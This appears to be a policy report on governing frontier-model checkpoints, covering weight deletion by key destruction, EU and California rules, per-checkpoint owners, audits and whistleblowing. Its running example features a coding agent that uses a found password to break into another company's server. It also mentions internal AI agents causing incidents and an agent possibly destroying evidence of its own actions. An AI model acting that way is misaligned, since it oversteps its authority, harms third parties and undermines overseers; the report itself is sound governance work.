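| 4 weeks | The tester deletes its copy of K88-A, and the company deletes K88-W | 182 | 4 | 2,271 TB |
| 12 weeks | All daily copies except K88 expire, five research exceptions start, and K88-A and K88-A4 move to secure storage | 11 | 3 | 41 TB |
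| 6 months | The five exceptions expire | 6 | 2 | 30 TB |

K88-W can go early because K88 holds exactly the same weights. Its deletion removes the copy that caused most concern and loses nothing.

At twelve weeks the company deletes 178 daily copies, two for each day except day 88. It keeps both copies of K88 and the single copies of K88-A and K88-A4. It moves K88-A and K88-A4 from the clusters where people worked with them to the isolated storage that holds K88, and adds a second copy of each so that both buildings have all three checkpoints. Isolated storage then holds six copies. Five weights-only copies, from days 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75, stay on the research cluster behind a restricted interface because researchers want them for a study of how abilities develop. They bring the total to eleven.

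After six months the company keeps only three sets of weights, with two copies of each, under its strictest controls. One of the three is K88-A4, which engineers could recreate from K88-A. The company keeps it because staff used it, and any question about its behaviour concerns those exact weights.

The twelve-week limit is a compromise. A shorter one would reduce the exposure sooner, but in 2026 nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign of trouble among OpenAI's agents and the decision to stop the test. Under a four-week limit, the daily copies from the time of that first sign would have been deleted before anyone understood they were evidence.

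Every exception has an owner, a reason and an expiry date. On that date, the owner either renews the exception in writing or lets it lapse. If the owner has left, their manager decides. Legal holds work the same way, except that the owner is a lawyer and the hold has a review date instead of an expiry date. Without a review date, a forgotten hold would keep its checkpoints indefinitely. For example, a hold on checkpoints from days 48 to 52 because of a dispute over training data would leave 21 copies at twelve weeks instead of eleven.

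### How to delete a checkpoint

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. A large storage system also spreads pieces of each file over many disks and often keeps older versions. Overwriting 12.6 terabytes in all these locations is slow, and it is easy to miss some.

Destroying the encryption key is faster. The storage system encrypts each checkpoint with its own key and keeps the keys in a dedicated, hardened device, as RAND already asks at SL2. When the device erases a key, every copy encrypted with it becomes unreadable at once, including those in backups. Somebody who holds the encrypted file would have to guess a 256-bit key, one of about $10^{77}$ possibilities. This works only under a few conditions:

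- Each checkpoint has a separate key. If all of them share one, the company can't destroy K87 without destroying K88.
- The key never left the device in readable form.
- Staff also erase the device's own backups, which contain the key.

Destroying a key doesn't affect copies made after decryption. The nightly backups, evaluation caches and converted K88-W from the earlier search could all be such copies. If a backup job read the decrypted weights and encrypted them again with its own key, that backup would still be readable after the original key was destroyed. So staff have to delete each copy listed in the register, then clear caches and backups separately. Partners delete their own copies and anything they made from them, and confirm this in writing. This is simpler if the partner worked on the developer's servers and never had a copy.

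Deletion can't be undone, so two people should approve it, one of them from outside the team that trained the model. That also makes it harder for an employee, or an AI agent with an employee's permissions, to destroy evidence of their own actions.

The team searches storage last, when it no longer has the weights to compare against, so it has to save a fingerprint beforehand. Hashes of the individual tables and a million sampled weights are enough. At two bytes each, the sampled weights take up 2 megabytes, about a millionth of the model's size. They are useless to a thief but still allow the similarity comparison described earlier.

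The register entry also stays, without a location, because the entries for the deleted checkpoint's descendants must still refer to it as their parent. It holds the fingerprint, the names of those who approved the deletion, the key device's log of the erasure, the partners' confirmations and the result of the search.

### What nobody can prove

With these records, a developer can show an auditor that it destroyed a particular key at a particular time and that a search of named systems found nothing. No record can establish that no copy exists anywhere, because the developer cannot search a thief's systems, and a partner's written confirmation is only as reliable as the partner's own records.

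A clean search still counts for something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a stray copy of a checkpoint exists, and the search would find it nine times in ten. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

Repeating the same search helps only if the first one missed the copy by accident. It still won't find a copy inside an encrypted archive that the tool can't read.

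Outsiders face a harder problem, because they also have to trust that the developer showed them every system. Computer scientists have designed protocols for proving that a small device has erased its memory. The device fills all of its memory with random data from the verifier and returns a value calculated from the whole. These protocols work only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the device has nowhere else to put the old data. Neither condition holds for a company with several data centres and an internet connection.

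Even completely deleting a checkpoint doesn't remove its abilities from related models that still exist. If the developer deleted K88 and K88-W but kept K88-A, anyone who stole K88-A could cheaply train away its refusals and have nearly the same model. The developer can also train a similar model again if it still has the data and code.

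## Who is accountable, in law and inside the company

A developer that keeps a checkpoint for years may have to explain who decided to keep it, who copied it and who let an agent run on it. Legislators have set out duties for released models in some detail, but their rules for intermediate checkpoints depend on a few definitions, most of which are based on when a product reaches customers. Company policies similarly name the people who approve a release but leave other checkpoints to whichever team has the files.

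### When duties begin in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single calculations).

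A developer can reach that figure long before it has anything to sell. Suppose a 90-day run performs $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations at a steady pace. It passes the threshold after

$$90 \times \frac{10^{25}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 1.8 \text{ days}$$

so all but the first of its daily checkpoints come from a model above the threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the training will reach it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A developer plans its computing in advance, so the two weeks may start before the run does. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

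Other parts of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act support the opposite reading. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development on models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. Recital 25 repeats this exclusion for research aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under a literal reading, a checkpoint on a research cluster is not a general-purpose AI model.

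The Commission's guidelines narrow the conflict by treating a model as a single thing whose life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Later development by the same company never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after the market launch, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). So once K88-A from the running example goes on sale in Europe, K88 and its other descendants are plausibly part of the model the company is accountable for. If the company abandons the whole run, there is no model on the market that they could be part of. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

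### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, for example as a download or through an online service. The Commission's FAQ also counts internal uses that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model used internally to answer a bank's customers would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of a developer's code would, or one that only helps to design its successor. Some legal scholars argue that any internal deployment triggers the Act, unless the model exists solely for scientific research.

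Under this definition, the Act may cover only one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that OpenAI sells that model in the EU. The internal research model, which did more of the damage, may fall outside the Act because OpenAI had never placed it on the market. The Act would still cover it if the Commission treated it as a version of a model already on sale.

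### What signatories of the EU code promise for unreleased weights

Companies can meet their duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and PPC Land reported that Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

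For unreleased weights, the chapter's appendix is quite specific:

| Aim | What signatories do |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | Keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store weights |
| Stop copies from leaving managed devices | Control access on every device with weights, with an alert when somebody copies them elsewhere |
| Protect files in storage and in transit | Encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated chip |
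| Limit who can reach the weights | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months |
| Slow down theft through an interface | Review the software that touches the weights, and use methods such as output limits |
| Reduce the insider risk | Check the backgrounds of staff who may get access |

These measures apply until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, whether or not anyone is using the model. They therefore cover the copy of K88 in the second building as well as the one on the training cluster. This is the clearest rule for stored checkpoints in any of these texts. The registry can contain less than the register described earlier. It needs only locations, so a company could comply without recording what a checkpoint descends from, whether it has safety training or who is responsible for it. Signatories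 may also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Under the code's glossary, such comparisons concern a single version of a model, so a company can apply the exemption checkpoint by checkpoint. This works well in the first weeks of a run but poorly for a checkpoint with extra training in hacking, because the code does not specify how to weigh one ability against another.

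Signatories also have to state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers. State hacking groups are covered only if the company judges that they belong under "other expected threat actors". Under the code, AI models can also be insiders.

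Under the code, a company may proceed with development, sale or use only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Its assessment must cover the most advanced versions of a model, including those with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. This includes helpful-only versions that customers never see. But the company must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, only when it places a model on the market, so it doesn't have to file a report for a model it keeps internal permanently. The report must describe the versions in use and how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

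### California's rules on unreleased weights and internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (statute quoted by METR). The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

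These developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Unlike the duty in the EU code, this one applies even before a model is released.

The law is weaker because each company writes its own rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a company that commits only to "appropriate" measures for protecting stored checkpoints has little to violate. It is also unclear whether the first 17 daily checkpoints of the 90-day run above are frontier models under the law, because the run passes $10^{26}$ operations on day 18. This gap matters less, because those checkpoints are the least worth stealing.

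Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore send K88-A to an outside tester, or let its whole staff use K88-A4, without deploying either. It would not have to publish the report that accompanies a new model, but the risk from staff use would still belong in its summary to the state.

The two sets of rules differ most on theft. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole a copy of K88 but had not yet used it, a Californian developer might have to report the theft to the AI Office but not to California.

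| Law or code | Released model | Model used only inside the company | Stored checkpoint that nobody uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights. Otherwise disputed | Probably, if it belongs to a model on the EU market. Doubtful if the run never produced one |
| EU code, for signatories | Yes | Security measures and a decision on use, but no report of its own | Security measures, unless a downloadable model is more capable |
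| California, SB 53 | Yes, with a public report | Risk assessment, with regular summaries to the state | Security only, as the developer's framework describes it |

The code uses the Act's concept of a model, so the doubts in the Act's row also apply to the code. New York's RAISE Act will add more state rules from January 1, 2027.

### Who signs off a release

All twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contain some provision on accountability. Not every leading developer has a framework, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight companies and lists frameworks for five, with none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

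The 2025 versions from the three leading American developers put the decision at or near the top:

| Framework | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board, receive the decision |
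| OpenAI, version 2 | The company's leadership | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends. A board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A governance body that reviews the safety case | The framework leaves open which body that is in a given case |

None of these documents names an owner for an individual checkpoint. Anthropic's officer came closest, since the job included approving relevant decisions on training as well as deployment. OpenAI's leaders can stop a model that reaches the Critical threshold during development, but they base that decision on a checkpoint that somebody else picked to represent the run. A release needs one decision about one set of weights, while staff far junior to the people in the table make hundreds of smaller decisions, such as who may copy a checkpoint to another cluster.

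The EU code goes into more detail on roles. Signatories satisfy its rule on responsibilities if, among other things:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees the management of systemic risk;
- executives who run research or products, such as a head of research, own the risks that their work creates, and pass parts of the job to managers below them;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process without running research or products;
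- an internal auditor or somebody similar tells the board whether it all works.

This is a sensible structure for a company, and it prevents the people who want to ship a model from being the only ones who judge its risks. However, the code suggests dividing the managers' work by research field or product, and a checkpoint often begins in one manager's area and ends up in another's.

### Four teams and one checkpoint

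In the running example, the training team made K88, and the security team runs the storage that holds it. A research team copied the weights and post-trained them into K88-A. A product team now uses K88-A4, a compressed version of K88-A, as a coding agent. The agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter another company's server.

| Team | What it controls | What it might reasonably assume |
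|---|---|---|
| Training | K88 and the records of the run | Its responsibility ended with the run |
| Security | Storage, encryption keys and access logs | Whoever uses a model watches its behaviour |
| Research | K88-W and K88-A | The product team tests whatever it runs |
| Product | The agent and its sessions | The research team handed over a tested model |

The product team ends the session within an hour and believes the matter is closed. But K88-A is still running in experiments on the research cluster, though nobody has decided that it should, and an outside tester has a copy. Compression seldom creates a behavior like this, so K88-A probably has it too. The researcher who trained K88-A has moved to another project. The security team could block access to the files, but it has no evidence about K88-A and no instruction to act.

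Meanwhile the deadline for the report to the AI Office approaches. The code's five days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the product team's does, the report is due on Sunday. Suppose the news has to pass from the product team to the research team, then to the security team, and finally to the lawyers. If each of the three handovers takes two days, the lawyers hear on the following Monday, a day late. If each handover succeeds four times in five, they hear at all with a probability of only

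$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's leaders likewise missed the significance of what an internal team had seen in May 2026.

### One named owner per checkpoint

A company can close most of these gaps by giving every checkpoint a single owner, whose name goes in the register. The following rules are inferences from the example:

- The head of a training run owns all of its checkpoints until somebody changes the weights of one.
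- A copy with the same weights keeps the same owner, wherever it is.
- Anyone who changes the weights, by further training or compression, owns the result. The work can't start until the register has their name.
- The owner receives every alert about the checkpoint, has a say in each new copy or use, and can stop anything that runs on it.
- An owner who leaves hands over in writing. Otherwise their manager becomes the owner that same day.

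Under these rules the head of training owns K88 and K88-W. A research lead owns K88-A, including the tester's copy, and the product lead takes over K88-A4 from the engineer who compressed it. On that Tuesday the alert goes straight to the product lead instead of passing through three teams, and the product lead stops the agent and calls the lawyers. The register lists K88-A as the parent of K88-A4, so the product lead also calls the research lead, who halts the experiments and writes to the tester.

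This doesn't take many people. The run in the example left 98 checkpoints, but one person owns nearly all of them, and most will expire without anybody else touching them. A new owner is added only when somebody creates a new model, which is also when new risks arise.

A company could make a scapegoat of a named owner by listing a junior engineer against a dangerous model and pointing to the register after an accident. The owner therefore needs real authority to stop the model, and the executive who accepted the risk has to remain answerable for that decision. The code's division of roles helps by placing ownership of the risk with executives first. Owners also have a conflict of interest, since a head of training wants the run to continue. The stopping and restarting rules in the approval form described earlier guard against this.

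### Internal audit

Somebody also has to check that the register is accurate and that owners do their jobs. In banks and listed companies, internal auditors do this. They are employees or contractors who report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could do the same, and distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around models, and of governance.

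Audits of individual models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. However, they cost the most, go out of date fastest, don't protect against theft, and may be infeasible for unreleased models that change quickly. Audits of systems suit checkpoints better. They examine weight security, access to unreleased models and incident response, and ordinary auditing skills are enough for much of this work. Audits of governance cover release decisions and the power to override them. Their findings stay valid longer because those arrangements change slowly.

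An auditor doesn't need to examine all 200 copies in the example. Suppose one copy in ten has no valid owner. If the auditor draws 30 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty entry is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

The method is good at revealing sloppy practice but can easily miss a rare exception. If only one of the 200 entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss it 85% of the time. Sampling the register also can't reveal copies that are missing from it, so the auditors should choose a few storage systems themselves and have them searched.

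Timing the audits is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover more than three generations of models. Under the schedule described earlier, the company deletes most of its daily checkpoints after twelve weeks, so even a quarterly auditor could arrive a week too late to see them. For those checkpoints, the auditor would have only the records of approvals, destroyed keys and exceptions.

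Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that internal audit would add friction, and they cite earlier work on how hard it is for auditors to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An auditor whose salary depends on the company may hesitate to report that its founder ignored a release rule. Gomez and colleagues describe a compromise in which an audit chief on the company's staff hires outside specialists. The chief can limit what the specialists see, which reduces the security risk, and the specialists make the findings more credible.

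Developers already buy outside tests of particular models and certificates for their general security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and external reviews mostly do not cover risks from internal use before release.

### Independent audits that include checkpoints

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to fill that space. Their proposal covers whole companies and explicitly includes models that only staff use, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions. They offer four assurance levels, which indicate how much an auditor has to take on trust:

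| Level | What the auditor relies on | State of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | The best of what happens today |
| AAL-2 | More private information, fewer unchecked statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

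The levels differ greatly in what an auditor can learn about checkpoints. An auditor at AAL-1 can assess the checkpoint that the company presents, but cannot know about one that the company leaves out. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the register with storage records and computing bills, and interview the people listed as owners. An auditor would need AAL-4 to confidently rule out undisclosed models, and nobody knows how to do that yet.

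Companies reasonably object that auditors who see training methods and weights become another route for leaks. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They suggest that a few auditors could study the most sensitive material at the company's offices, with the full report going to the board and a shortened version to the public. The public benefit then depends on how much the shortened version contains.

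The evaluator's independence is the other weak point, since the company usually chooses and pays its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Their case for more audits calls for some caution because some contributors work at organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, which evaluate AI models and could gain from wider auditing, though the proposed limits would bind those organisations too.

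The EU code already requires independent outside evaluators for many models with systemic risk. This requirement is part of the full assessment, which signatories must complete before a market launch, so it does not guarantee outside evaluation of any other checkpoint. A signatory is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. An open call lasting 20 business days would count as a search.

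### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators could suit checkpoints better than periodic audits, because they can follow a training run from week to week. After the alert of June 27, 2026, an evaluator who could read OpenAI's alerts and insist on an answer would have had 22 days to press for a halt before staff stopped the cyber test.

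To be useful for checkpoints, embedded evaluators would need to see the register, the alerts and the safety cases for runs in progress, including runs that the company never intends to turn into a product. They would also need to be free to publish their findings without the company's permission, within limits on trade secrets. An evaluator who has access only to a release candidate does the same job as before being embedded.

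Critics of close supervision in other industries worry that inspectors come to share the views of the people they work beside. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors matter even more for embedded evaluators, who depend on the company for access every day. Rotating the evaluators and paying them from a common fund would help, as would letting them report directly to the board, so that a finding about a head of research doesn't have to go through that person's department.

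### Employees who report problems

Staff often know about a misplaced checkpoint long before any auditor does. The EU code lists signs that a company has a healthy attitude to risk, such as reporting channels that people use, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it. These are examples, so a signatory could adopt some and skip others. The EU's separate whistleblower directive applies whether or not a company has signed.

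SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a storage engineer or a contractor who maintains the backups might not, although they are the people most likely to find an unregistered copy of K88.

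The standard of danger is also a problem, because someone who finds a large folder with no owner can't tell without opening it whether it holds a forgotten early checkpoint or a helpful-only model. A company could avoid this by letting any employee or contractor report an unowned checkpoint to the internal auditors without first judging how dangerous it is.
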